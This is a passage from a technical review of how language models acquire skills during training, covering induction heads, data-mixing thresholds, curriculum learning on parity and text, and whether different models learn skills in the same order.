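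All three numbers start at zero. At first, only a better classifier reduces the loss, by ruling out labels that are absent from the sequence. Better attention doesn't help yet because the classifier cannot use its output. The loss initially falls by (L − N)/(L(2N + 1)) for each unit of ξ, or 0.044 with 32 labels and eight per sequence. As ξ grows, better attention also begins to reduce the loss, which soon falls steeply.

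If every label appears in every sequence, L equals N and there are no absent labels to rule out. The initial slope is then zero, and the network starts at a saddle. Reddy trained a simplified induction head and a classifier together on such data with six seeds. Only two runs learned to copy; the other four improved slowly and settled on a worse solution. Copying was harder to learn, even though the task had fewer labels, because the first step towards it no longer reduced the loss. The full transformer also failed to learn copying reliably on such data.

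Reddy's account also explains why copying and memorising compete. Either strategy can remove nearly all the error on bursty sequences, so the one that develops first leaves little gradient for the other. More types slow memorisation, and more matching examples speed up copying. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) supports the point about copying by proving that, in long sequences made up mostly of irrelevant items, the gradient that builds the copying circuit is proportional to the number of relevant examples.

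### Enough tasks to require a general method

In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a threshold in the variety of training tasks. Each task was a hidden linear rule, y = w·x plus random noise. The transformer saw several pairs of x and y and had to predict y for a new x. They varied how many different values of w appeared during training.

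A model can solve this problem by comparing the examples with every rule from training and averaging those rules, with more weight on the ones that fit better. Alternatively, it can estimate a new rule directly by ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains the example outputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. I is the identity matrix, which keeps the estimate from becoming too large. Suppose the training rules have slopes of 1 and 3 and the examples come from a line with slope 5. The averaging method can never give a slope above 3, but ridge regression approaches 5 as examples accumulate.

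Below a certain number of training rules, the transformers behaved like the averaging method and did poorly on new rules. Above that number, they behaved like ridge regression, although averaging would still have been the best strategy for the rules they had trained on. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) attributes this kind of switch to models learning to memorise and to generalise at different speeds, which fits Reddy's account.

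This threshold separates models trained on different data. It is not itself a sharp transition during training, since a model above it could learn ridge regression suddenly or gradually.

### Many small jumps in a smooth curve

Predicting the text in most language-model corpora requires a huge number of skills, some used far more often than others. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that knowledge comes in indivisible skills, which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently used skills first. If the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss that remains after n skills is roughly proportional to n^(−α). Many separate jumps, one per skill, then add up to the smooth loss curve that researchers usually observe.

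Suppose each token in a text requires one of four skills, and a model learns a skill after seeing 12,000 tokens that require it. The model's loss on a token is 3 nats before it has learned the required skill and 1 nat afterwards.

| Skill | Share of tokens | Total training tokens when learned | Average loss afterwards (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 25,000 | 2.04 |
| B | 24% | 50,000 | 1.56 |
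| C | 16% | 75,000 | 1.24 |
| D | 12% | 100,000 | 1.00 |

With four skills, the average loss still falls in visible steps. But if there were 10,000 skills with frequencies proportional to 1/k, only about one token in 9,800 would require the thousandth most common skill. Learning it would cut the loss on those tokens by 2 nats and the average loss by 0.0002 nats.

Changing a skill's share of the data changes when the model learns it. If D's share rises to 24 per cent and A's falls to 36 per cent, the model learns D after 50,000 tokens instead of 100,000, and A after about 33,000 instead of 25,000. Each jump is still as large as before on the tokens that require the skill. The theory therefore explains how data can affect when a jump happens, but it assumes that skills arrive suddenly and does not explain why.

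Michaud and colleagues illustrated the theory with a network that learned many parity puzzles, some more common than others. The evidence from language models is less clear. As models grew, the loss fell abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others, perhaps because some tokens depend on several skills.

### Facts that a model does not learn

In the quantization example, a rare skill only takes longer to learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that rarity can have a much larger effect. The researchers mixed invented biographies, which gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, with ordinary web pages. They trained models with the Pythia architecture on the mixture and tested whether the models could complete the facts.

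A model with 70 million weights was trained on 32 billion tokens, including repeated passes through 320,000 biographies. Its accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up between 10 and 25 per cent of the training text, and improved steadily only above 30 per cent. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero at shares of up to 30 per cent but about 80 per cent at a share of 40 per cent. With the share held fixed, accuracy also rose from near zero to over 60 per cent once the model was large enough. The loss on biographies showed the same thresholds, so exact-match scoring cannot fully explain the jumps.

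Gu and colleagues attribute the thresholds to limited capacity. Suppose a model can store M bits of information and uses each bit where it reduces the total loss most. If biographies make up a share r of the text and each fact has a probability p of appearing within that share, a bit spent on facts reduces the loss by rp. A bit spent on web text reduces it by approximately

(1 − r) · A · α · M^(−(α+1))

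where A and α describe how the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. In a small model, web text offers the larger reduction and takes all the capacity. As the model grows, the remaining patterns in web text become less valuable, until facts are the better use of the next bit. Since all the facts are equally common, they all become worth learning at the same model size.

Under this argument, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues estimated an exponent of 1.283 from losses on web text, which means that a model with ten times the capacity could learn facts about 19 times as rare. They measured an exponent of 1.152 with biographies of varying frequency, which corresponds to facts about 14 times as rare.

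They also tested the argument by removing some of the biographies. With all 1.28 million biographies making up a low share of the training data, the model with 410 million weights learned almost none. When they kept 56.25 per cent of the biographies and repeated them more often to fill the same share, it learned about 40 per cent of the original set. When they kept 62.5 per cent, accuracy was near zero. The total amount of biographical text was the same each time, so the difference came from how often each fact appeared.

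These results fit the capacity argument well, but speed may also play a role. The theory describes a fully trained model that makes the best possible use of its capacity, and real training may never produce such a model. A model could also fail to learn a rare fact because it forgets it between exposures.

The thresholds are also sharp partly because the biographies are uniform. Facts in a real encyclopedia vary in difficulty and frequency, so they would cross their thresholds at different points and the total learned would rise more smoothly. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the thresholds to apply to individual facts.

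### Local patterns before deeper structure

Other properties of data besides frequency also affect the order of learning. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a model that relied on the nearest noun would predict "is", so it has to use the structure of the whole phrase to get the verb right. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) studied this problem with an invented grammar. Each sentence starts as a hidden symbol that expands into two or three others, which expand in turn until the sentence has 8 to 27 tokens. A transformer has to predict the last token.

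There are eight possible tokens, so guessing evenly costs 2.08 nats. Parley calculated from the grammar what the loss should be if a model used only part of the structure. In the main experiment, the transformer's loss levelled off near these values:

| What the model uses | Calculated loss (nats) | Step of the checkpoint examined |
|---|---|---|
| The two preceding tokens, without knowing which rule produced them | 1.21 | 1,024 |
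| The two preceding tokens, knowing that they belong to a group of three | 0.69 | 16,384 |
| Two levels of the grammar | 0.35 | 262,144 |
| All three levels | 0.26 | 2,097,152 |

To check this reading of the plateaus, Parley trained simple classifiers to recover the grammar's hidden symbols from the transformer's internal signals. Each symbol became recoverable at the stage that required it. The model probably learns local patterns first because nearby tokens correlate more strongly with the answer than deeper symbols do, so it can find those patterns with fewer examples.

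The mixture of sentence shapes causes one of these plateaus. The last token can complete a group of either two or three, and at first the model cannot distinguish the two cases. If every expansion produces three symbols, this ambiguity is absent and the calculated loss for the first stage is 0.69 instead of 1.21. The same kind of transformer can therefore learn without this plateau when the data lacks the mixture.

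Parley's formulas predict the height of each plateau but not its length. Each checkpoint in the table also comes at 8 to 16 times as many steps as the one before, so drops that look steep on a logarithmic axis could take up much of the run. Lubana and colleagues come closer to predicting when a jump happens. They compare learning which words can go together in their invented language to adding links to a network until most of it suddenly becomes connected, a process called *percolation*. Their model predicts how the timing of the jump shifts when they change the regularities in the data.

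### Practice on test-like tasks

Test scores can also jump because some models have had more practice at the kind of task being tested. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined developers' legitimate use of similar questions and formats in training, rather than leaked test questions. To make models more comparable, they gave each one the same additional training on task-related examples before testing it.

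The advantage of newer models over older ones with similar training compute then largely disappeared. Apparent emergence also shrank, because smaller models began to score above chance on MMLU and the math word problems in GSM8K. Part of the original jump may therefore have come from models learning how to answer such questions, rather than gaining the knowledge or reasoning ability behind the answers.

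The extra training could also have taught the smaller models something new, making the ability learnable at a smaller size rather than revealing one they already had. One way to distinguish these explanations is to train a model on the format of one test and see whether its score improves on questions from unrelated subjects. If only the practised subjects improve, the extra training probably taught their content.

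Unequal practice cannot explain the delayed improvement that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and GSM8K, because all their models used the same mixture.

### Did the mixture cause the jump or only time it?

If changing the data mixture moves a jump, the data affect when the jump happens. They may not be what makes it sudden, and the jump may not require that particular proportion. One useful test is to measure the emergence time T at several shares r of the relevant text. If the model only needs a fixed amount of that text, T multiplied by r stays constant, so halving r doubles T.

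Gu and colleagues' model with 70 million weights followed this rule when biographies made up more than 40 per cent of the text. Below that share, the number of training steps needed to learn them grew much faster. At 25 per cent, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the researchers had projected from larger shares using a power law. At 20 per cent, they made the run 16 times as long, extending it to 512 billion tokens. By then the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. Reducing the share of biographies therefore delayed learning at first and then prevented it for all practical purposes. The model might still have learned eventually, but the length of the extended run makes a simple delay unlikely.

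Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the two effects more directly. They trained small language models on web text and recorded when induction heads began to form. The number of steps closely followed

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for batches of 16 and 780 for batches of 512. The larger batches take fewer steps but use about nine times as many tokens. For the Pythia training recipe, the formula gives about 390 steps, shortly before the checkpoint at step 512, where copying was still practically absent. This is plausible because the formula dates the first rise in attention, and correct copying comes later.

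The researchers then varied how many sequences contained repeated pairs of tokens, while keeping B and C fixed. More repetition made induction heads stronger and made them form faster once they had started, but did not significantly change when they started. At the lowest level of repetition, they did not form at all. The evidence that repetition does not affect the starting point is fairly weak, because the correlation was −0.64 across only a few settings.

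A second experiment showed that the kind of repetition matters as well as the amount. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair recurred, and how reliably the same second token then followed it. Induction heads formed when the recurrence rate was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.3, but not when the two values were swapped. Both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs, but in the second, copying the earlier second token is right only one time in ten, so an induction head is of little use.

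Sequence length affects both the data and the difficulty of the task. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer sequences usually made induction heads form earlier, whereas *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer sequences delayed them. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with other work this way: longer stretches of natural text provide more tokens per step and more repetition, but also more irrelevant tokens to search through. The balance between these effects can differ from task to task.

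To find out whether the data make a jump sudden, researchers need to compare how sharp the jump is as well as when it happens. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), raising the number of relevant examples in bursty sequences tended to remove an early phase in which the model memorised answers. Raising the share of bursty sequences made accuracy climb more smoothly and the phases less distinct. The model still acquired the ability, but less abruptly, so the original mixture partly caused the suddenness. If the jump had come earlier but stayed just as sharp, the mixture would have explained only its timing, and the suddenness would have come from the learning process.

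## Whether changing the order of the data changes the stages

A developer can also keep the same texts and change only the order in which the model reads them. This directly tests whether training has built-in stages, because stages that appear in the same sequence under very different data orders cannot come from the data order. Random shuffles are too similar to one another to test this well, so researchers sort the data instead.

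### Difficulty scores and pacing

A curriculum has two parts. A *scoring function* rates the difficulty of each example, and a *pacing function* sets how quickly training moves from easy examples to hard ones. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019) uses this division, and notes that changing the pacing can have much the same effect as raising the learning rate.

Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, scored web text in six ways, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary and how far a program could compress it. They split the text into N groups of equal size, from easiest to hardest, and chose how many tokens tᵢ to take from group i out of a total of T. Two of their pacing rules are

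linear: tᵢ = T / N

quadratic: tᵢ = T · (i + 1)² / Σⱼ (j + 1)²

With ten groups, linear pacing takes 10 per cent of the tokens from each group. Quadratic pacing takes 0.8 per cent from the easiest group and 24 per cent from the hardest, so it changes the data mixture as well as the order. To test order alone, researchers need linear pacing or a strict sort in which the model trains on every example once.

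### Starting small

The idea of training networks this way is older than language models. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained networks on sentences with relative clauses, such as "the dogs that the boy sees run", where "run" has to agree with "dogs" rather than the nearer noun "boy". Networks with a full memory from the start failed to learn the task. They succeeded when their memory was very short at first and gradually grew, which limited what they could take in early on.

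Elman's earlier paper, *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*, reports that presenting the input in increments also worked. Unlike a growing memory, which changes the learner, this method changes the order of the data.

Rohde and Plaut (1999) challenged Elman's conclusion in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*. Their earlier conference paper, *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, had reported that recurrent networks could learn artificial languages of this kind without starting on simplified inputs. If so, the task did not require starting small, although doing so may have helped under Elman's training settings.

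Bengio and colleagues gave the method its modern name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, credit them with showing that it could speed up training and improve final performance on various tasks. Neither benefit requires a different sequence of stages, since a network could pass through the same stages faster.

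### Why parity has such a long plateau

On parity puzzles, the choice of early examples can decide whether a network learns anything in the time available. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them:

χ_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, for all i in S

The network has to discover S, the set of relevant bits. The answer is −1 if an odd number of those bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. With 20 relevant bits out of 100, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets.

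When every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, a network that has found 19 of the 20 relevant bits still does no better than chance. The product of those 19 differs from the right answer by a factor of the missing bit, which is random, so the two agree only half the time. Cornacchia and Mossel point out that a parity of k bits is uncorrelated with any function of fewer than k bits. Gradient descent improves a network by following partial correlations of this kind, which are absent here.

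*Sparse* inputs, in which nearly all the bits are +1, do contain partial correlations. If exactly one bit is −1, the answer is −1 if that bit is relevant and +1 if it isn't, so a single example settles the question for that bit. More generally, if the bits are independent and have an average value of μ, the covariance between the answer and a relevant bit is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

The covariance between an irrelevant bit and the parity label is zero. With uniform inputs, the mean of each bit, μ, is 0, so the covariance is also zero for relevant bits. If each bit is +1 with a probability of 0.975, μ is 0.95, and the covariance for a relevant bit in a 20-bit parity is 0.037. This is about four times the random error of an estimate from 1,024 examples, so one batch is often enough to tell relevant bits from irrelevant ones.

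Cornacchia and Mossel tested this by training a two-layer network with 100 hidden units to compute a 20-bit parity. They trained it on sparse inputs until it answered them correctly, then switched to uniform ones. The network learned the parity within 16,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. A network trained on uniform inputs from the start was still doing no better than chance after 25,000 epochs.

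The error on uniform test inputs stayed at one half throughout the sparse phase and fell rapidly to zero after the switch, so the researchers determined when the jump happened by choosing when to switch. When they moved gradually from sparse to uniform inputs, the error fell slowly instead. For the same network and puzzle, the pacing therefore determined whether the gain was sudden. The choice of test also contributed to the plateau. By the time of the switch, the network could already answer sparse inputs, and a test that included them would have shown this.

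A starting distribution can be too sparse. On a parity with 10 relevant bits out of 100, training took more than 100,000 steps whether the probability of a +1 was near one half or 0.999. At 0.999, about 90 per cent of the inputs consist entirely of +1s, so the model cannot learn from them which bits matter.

Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed puzzles on which their method fails. In these puzzles, one parity applies to inputs with few +1s and a different parity applies to inputs with many. A network that starts on inputs with few +1s learns the first parity, which does not help it find the second. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of steps, there is a puzzle of this type that the curriculum does not help a standard network learn in a reasonable time.

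### Sparse examples from the same pool

In that experiment, the network without a curriculum never saw the sparse inputs, so the result mixes the effect of order with the effect of better data. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) made a fairer comparison in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. Both networks trained on the same pool of inputs, a small share ρ of which was sparse. One trained on random batches from the whole pool, while the other trained only on the sparse inputs at first and then on the whole pool.

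They proved that order can matter even then. If ρ is below about 1/d⁴, a two-layer network with the curriculum can learn a parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. Without the curriculum, no fully connected network of similar size can do so in fewer than about d² steps, at least when the parity has six or more relevant bits and the gradients contain some noise. Doubling the input length therefore roughly doubles the training needed with the curriculum and quadruples the minimum needed without it.

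The proof covers networks trained one layer at a time, but Abbe and colleagues also trained ordinary networks with four hidden layers on a parity of 5 bits out of 100, using ten seeds and batches of 64. The curriculum reduced the number of distinct examples the network needed, and the benefit was largest when ρ, the sparse share of the pool, was 1 per cent. About half of all random batches then contain no sparse example, and in the rest one or two are averaged with more than 60 uninformative ones. Lowering ρ increased the number of training steps needed without the curriculum but had no effect with it.

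The curriculum did harm when half the pool was sparse. Random batches then contain plenty of sparse inputs, so a separate phase for them probably delays the rest of the training. The curriculum also helped less on puzzles that add several parities together. For a sum of a 5-bit parity and an unrelated 6-bit one, it sped up learning only for the 5-bit part.

Even this comparison does not hold the data fixed. Both networks draw on the same pool, but by any given step the network with the curriculum has seen far more sparse examples than the shuffled one. The experiments do show that concentrating the informative examples at the start can shorten a plateau, sometimes by a large factor.

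Parity is an extreme case because uniform inputs give no partial signal. Most text gives some, since even a model that knows only which words are common can predict better than chance. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) found that a network learned examples in about the same order whether the data was sorted easy-first or shuffled randomly. A hard-first order could make the network learn difficult examples sooner. Easy-first sorting may therefore change little because networks tend to learn in that order anyway.

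### Language models that learn faster from sorted text

Zhang and colleagues trained more than 200 language models to see whether curricula help with ordinary text. Most had 500 million weights and were trained on 10 billion tokens. The researchers measured average accuracy on eight tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

The simplest experiment compared training on one fixed set of text, sorted from easy to hard, with training on the same text shuffled. With five of the six difficulty scores, the sorted runs were ahead of the shuffled run until about 4 billion tokens, but most of this lead had gone by the end. Sorting by variety of vocabulary gave the best result, with a peak accuracy 1.8 per cent higher than the shuffled run's, reached in 17.9 per cent fewer steps.

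Zhang and colleagues report that their experiments took 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps to match shuffled training. The 45 per cent figure is for a run that reached 99.5 per cent of the shuffled run's best accuracy. Among runs that fully matched it, the largest saving they report is 41.7 per cent. The run with that saving went from easy to hard examples ten times, once in every billion tokens, instead of once over the whole run.

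A sorted run might do well early only because its early text is better. To check, Zhang and colleagues took the text that some of the sorted models had read before their best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models beat the ordinary shuffled run but did worse than the sorted ones. The gain therefore came partly from which texts the models read and partly from their order.

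The advantage sometimes lasted after the curriculum ended. After the first 10 billion tokens, the researchers trained the models from both the sorted and the shuffled runs on the same 10 billion new tokens in random order. The model that had started with text sorted by variety of vocabulary, and continued from its best checkpoint, finished 3.5 per cent ahead of the shuffled one. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the lead was about 3.1 per cent.

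These results are good evidence that the order of the data affects how fast a model learns. They are weaker evidence about whether it changes the stages, because an average over eight tests can rise faster whether or not the model learns its skills in a different sequence. Zhang and colleagues also used a single learning rate in their main experiments. Pacing can act like a higher learning rate, so some of the gain might disappear if they tuned the rate for shuffled text.

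### The same samples in four orders

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, looked at the stages themselves. They cut the Pile, the corpus behind the Pythia models, into samples of 2,048 tokens. They then trained Pythia models on the same samples in four orders, for up to 300 billion tokens. One order was a random shuffle, and each of the others sorted the samples from low to high on one score:

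| Order | Score of a sample | Average correlation with a model's loss on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Acquisition | Average age at which people learn its words | 0.62 |
| Frequency | Average frequency of its words in English, on a logarithmic scale | 0.73 |
| Verb Variation | Number of different verbs divided by the square root of the number of verbs | 0.76 |

A sample with 100 verbs, 60 of them different, has a Verb Variation score of 6. The correlations are positive, so samples with higher scores were generally harder to predict. But a teacher would find the orders odd. For example, the Frequency order starts with rare words. The scoring program also gave 0 to words missing from its lists, which pushed computer code and tables of numbers towards the start. Code is easy for a language model to predict, even though few people find it easy to read.

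Elgaar and Amiri trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, on the data in all four orders. Because of the cost, they trained models with 1 billion weights only on shuffled text and in the Verb Variation order. They used the same learning-rate curve and the same recipe otherwise as the original Pythia models.

To find phases, Elgaar and Amiri fitted a hidden Markov model to 14 statistics of the weights, as Hu and colleagues had done. The same five states described training under all four orders. Models trained in the Frequency order stayed longer in one intermediate state, while those trained in the other two sorted orders stayed longer in a later one before reaching the final state. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that sorting changes how long a model spends in each phase and which data it sees during that phase, but doesn't create new phases.

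### Effects on particular skills

The sorted models did not simply end up better or worse than the shuffled ones. Elgaar and Amiri tested grammar with BLiMP's pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. One group of pairs tests whether a question word fills a gap in the sentence, as in "I know what Anna bought" against "I know what Anna bought the book". Another tests phrases such as "at most" in negative sentences, as in "no student read fewer than three books" against "no student read at most three books". Final accuracy, in per cent, was:

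| Weights | Question words: Verb Variation | Question words: shuffled | Difference | "At most": Frequency | "At most": shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 54.6 | 42.4 | +12.2 | 35.5 | 61.9 | −26.4 |
| 31 million | 74.2 | 55.5 | +18.7 | 62.6 | 63.1 | −0.5 |
| 70 million | 77.5 | 63.9 | +13.6 | 43.8 | 75.5 | −31.7 |
| 160 million | 76.2 | 75.0 | +1.2 | 80.5 | 95.3 | −14.8 |
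| 410 million | 82.2 | 83.7 | −1.5 | 89.1 | 85.6 | +3.5 |

On average, the Verb Variation order raised accuracy on question words by about 9 points, and the Frequency order lowered it on "at most" by about 14. Both differences vanished or reversed slightly at 410 million weights.

These figures probably overstate the typical effect of order, because Elgaar and Amiri selected the tests on which the differences were large and recurred. The effect also varies erratically with model size. On "at most", the Frequency order lowered the score by 26 points at 14 million weights, by almost nothing at 31 million and by 32 points at 70 million, which suggests that chance plays a large part. Two other orders also lowered scores on this test. The Verb Variation models averaged about 13 points below the shuffled ones, and the Age of Acquisition models about 9.

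Elgaar and Amiri suggest that sorting the data by Verb Variation helped the model with question words by giving it early practice with varied verbs. But they sorted from low to high, so the samples with the most varied verbs came last. The model may instead have done well because it had read those samples shortly before the test.

To test whether the direction of sorting matters, they trained a model with 31 million weights on the Verb Variation order in reverse. Its average accuracy on eight general tests was lower than with the original order for most of the run, and the late advantage of the original order disappeared. Direction therefore mattered in this run. Recency could again be the reason, because the reversed run ended on samples with few verbs, such as lists, markup and code, which do not resemble the tests.

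### How far the shared phases can be trusted

The hidden Markov model described all four data orders with one set of states. It could still have given one order a state of its own if the weights from that run had differed enough, so the shared set did not guarantee that the orders would agree. But with only five states for a run of 300 billion tokens, the model can miss fairly large differences between orders.

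The order of the data seems to affect the output layer late in training. In shuffled models of up to 160 million weights, a few directions abruptly came to dominate that layer, and the loss got worse at about the same time. The sorted models had no such sharp change in the output layer late in training. If phases were defined by the output layer, shuffled training would have a final phase that sorted training lacks, but the five-state map puts all the runs in the same final state.

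Elgaar and Amiri also measured the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradients across batches divided by the squared size of the average gradient. In models with 14 to 70 million weights, shuffled text tended to produce noisier gradients than sorted text, particularly late in training. In models with 160 million or more weights, the gap was smaller and less consistent. At 410 million weights, the output layers also looked much the same in every order. Elgaar and Amiri do not treat the runs with 1 billion weights as evidence of a lasting advantage for sorted text.

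The shared map comes only from the smallest models, which have 14 million weights. Order affects the other measures most at this size, so these models are a sensible place to look for its effects. The map doesn't show whether larger models also share phases, although their smaller differences on the other measures make this plausible. The fit excluded the reversed run, which might have disturbed the phases most.

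The map also describes the models' weights rather than their abilities. Two models could pass through the same five states while one learned question words before "at most" and the other learned "at most" first. To rule this out, researchers would need to know when each skill emerged under each data order, which the final scores in the table don't show.

All the runs also used the same learning-rate schedule. The size and spread of the weights depend on how far each step moves them, so a shared schedule could produce the same phases whatever the text. A full test of whether the progression is intrinsic would have varied the schedule. Changing the data order also changed which text the model was trained on while the learning rate was high and which came after it had fallen.

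Sorting by language scores also changed the mix of sources over the course of training. The Frequency order put more program code and technical questions and answers near the start, more medical abstracts in the middle and more web pages towards the end. The experiment therefore cannot show that difficulty, rather than subject matter, caused the differences in grammar or stability. Elgaar and Amiri propose sorting within each source to separate the two. However, the changing sources make the experiment a stricter test of whether the phases are shared. The phases appeared despite a much larger change than a new random shuffle, which makes this the best evidence so far that the broad phases of a small language model do not depend on data order.

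### When an example has most influence

If phases keep their sequence but vary in length, the same text could still matter more at some times than at others. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured this. The *influence* of one training example on another is the change in loss on the second if the first counted slightly more in training. They estimate it from the covariance of the two losses, ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ, over many settings of the weights near a checkpoint:

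influence of i on j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

A negative value means that the first example helps with the second. Usual methods treat influence as fixed for the whole run. Lee and colleagues argue that it should peak at a transition, using the same Bayesian theory that lies behind the local learning coefficient. Suppose the learner is divided between an old solution, with probability π, and a new one, with probability 1 − π. The covariance then gains an extra term:

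π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in average loss between the two solutions. If the loss on each example is 2 nats lower under the new solution, the term is 1 when the two solutions are equally likely and 0.04 when one has a probability of 99 per cent. The peak is highest for the examples that the transition affects most.

They tested this by training a two-layer linear network, of the kind Saxe and colleagues had solved exactly, on the properties of animals and plants. The network separated animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds. During the earlier step, training on "dog" helped it learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. Later, as it learned to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" made the network's predictions about "sparrow" worse. The influence of one example on another peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction.

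The researchers then removed single examples for short periods and retrained the network. Removing an example did the most damage at its predicted peak, which shows that the measure identifies when an example affects learning. In language models, Lee and colleagues report that the influence of tokens such as delimiters and repeated sequences changes suddenly, at times that match known stages.

These results suggest how a curriculum could lengthen or shorten a phase without changing the order of the phases. Text that supports a skill may do little if it arrives long before the model can use it, and a transition may take longer if the relevant text is scarce when the model needs it. A shuffled corpus would hide this effect because it supplies every common kind of text in every period. However, the removal experiment measured loss on other examples and did not test whether the timing of the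 transition changed. A language-model experiment could test this by withholding one kind of text around the time of the transition it normally influences, adding it back later, and checking whether the transition is delayed until the text returns.

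## Whether different models acquire skills in the same order

Researchers can test for built-in stages by checking whether existing models acquired the same skills in the same order, which takes less compute than training new models on sorted text. The existing models mostly learned from shuffled text, so a stable order would be an *implicit curriculum*, one that nobody planned.

The argument from a shared order to built-in stages has three premises:

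1. Different models acquire skills in the same order.
2. The models differ in data, architecture, size and training schedule, so none of these can explain the agreement.
3. The only other thing they have in common is the way neural networks learn.

If all three hold, the learning process itself sets the order. This is a stronger claim than saying the progression is intrinsic, since an intrinsic progression could still reflect the overall make-up of the training text.

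### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

Liu and colleagues test a version of this idea that they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a skill should emerge no later than any skill that combines it with another. Skills should emerge in a similar order in different models, and tasks with similar internal representations in a model should have similar learning curves.

The study uses 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. Simple tasks include turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and translating a French word. Composite tasks chain such steps together. To turn "hola" into "olleh", for example, a model has to translate the word into "hello" and then reverse it. An answer counts only if it is exactly right.

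The models have between 410 million and 13 billion weights. They come from the Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 families and from the LLM360 project, which published Amber and Crystal, with 7 billion weights each. Amber was trained mainly on natural language, and Crystal on a mixture with more code. Liu and colleagues examined about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, though the Pythia runs end at 300 billion.

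Copying emerged first. Changing letter case and working out who a pronoun refers to also came early, followed by plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last, if at all.

### How closely the orders agree

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and computed the Spearman rank correlation. Without ties, this is

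ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and five tasks in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours give 0.9. With accuracy above 80 per cent as the pass mark, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. If there are few ties, a correlation of 0.81 typically means that two models agree on which of two tasks came first about four times in five.

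Liu and colleagues list nine models in their main text, which would give 36 pairs, but they report 45 correlations. Their table includes a tenth model, a Pythia with 2.8 billion weights, which would bring the number of pairs to 45. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the mean correlation is 0.82 without that model.

Tasks that a model never learned matter more. Liu and colleagues tied them at the end of the ranking, so two models count as agreeing about any task that neither learns. Suppose two models both learn the same 60 tasks out of 100, in unrelated orders, and never learn the other 40. Their rank correlation would still be about 0.77 on average. The real effect depends on how many tasks the models never learned. Twelve composite tasks ended with reversing a word, and scores on these usually stayed at zero. If only those twelve tied at the end, the same calculation would give 0.34.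 The reported 0.81 is well above that, but it partly measures agreement about which tasks are too hard. A correlation computed only on tasks that both models learned would measure how far they agree about order.

Chance passes could also distort the ranking, since some tests have 20 questions or fewer. A model with a true accuracy of 0.7 has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least eight of ten questions right. Liu and colleagues checked for this by requiring a model to stay above the pass mark for three checkpoints in a row. The mean correlation was then 0.79, so lucky passes do not explain the agreement.

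### Do simple skills come before the composites built from them?

The composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components in 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent). It emerged before only one component in 19 cases (25 per cent), which Liu and colleagues call weak inversions, and before both in three cases (4 per cent), called strong inversions. If the three emergence times were unrelated and never tied, each outcome would occur a third of the time, so composites tend to emerge later than their components.

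Some of the 54 cases are weak support, because a composite that a model never learns cannot come before its components. The three strong inversions all involve giving a first letter, and they may reflect the tests more than the models. In the simple version of this task, the model sees a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while in the composites it sees a single word. The supposed component may therefore be harder than the step the composite requires.

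A composite skill could emerge after its components without depending on them, because it is harder or rarer in the training text. Liu and colleagues say that the dependencies are part of their task design and may not exist inside the model. They cite a stricter definition from work by Mayee Chen and colleagues on post-training, in which one skill supports another if training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second. An experimenter could apply this definition to pretraining by removing text that uses a component skill and measuring how much later the composite emerges.

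### Reconstructing a learning curve from internal representations

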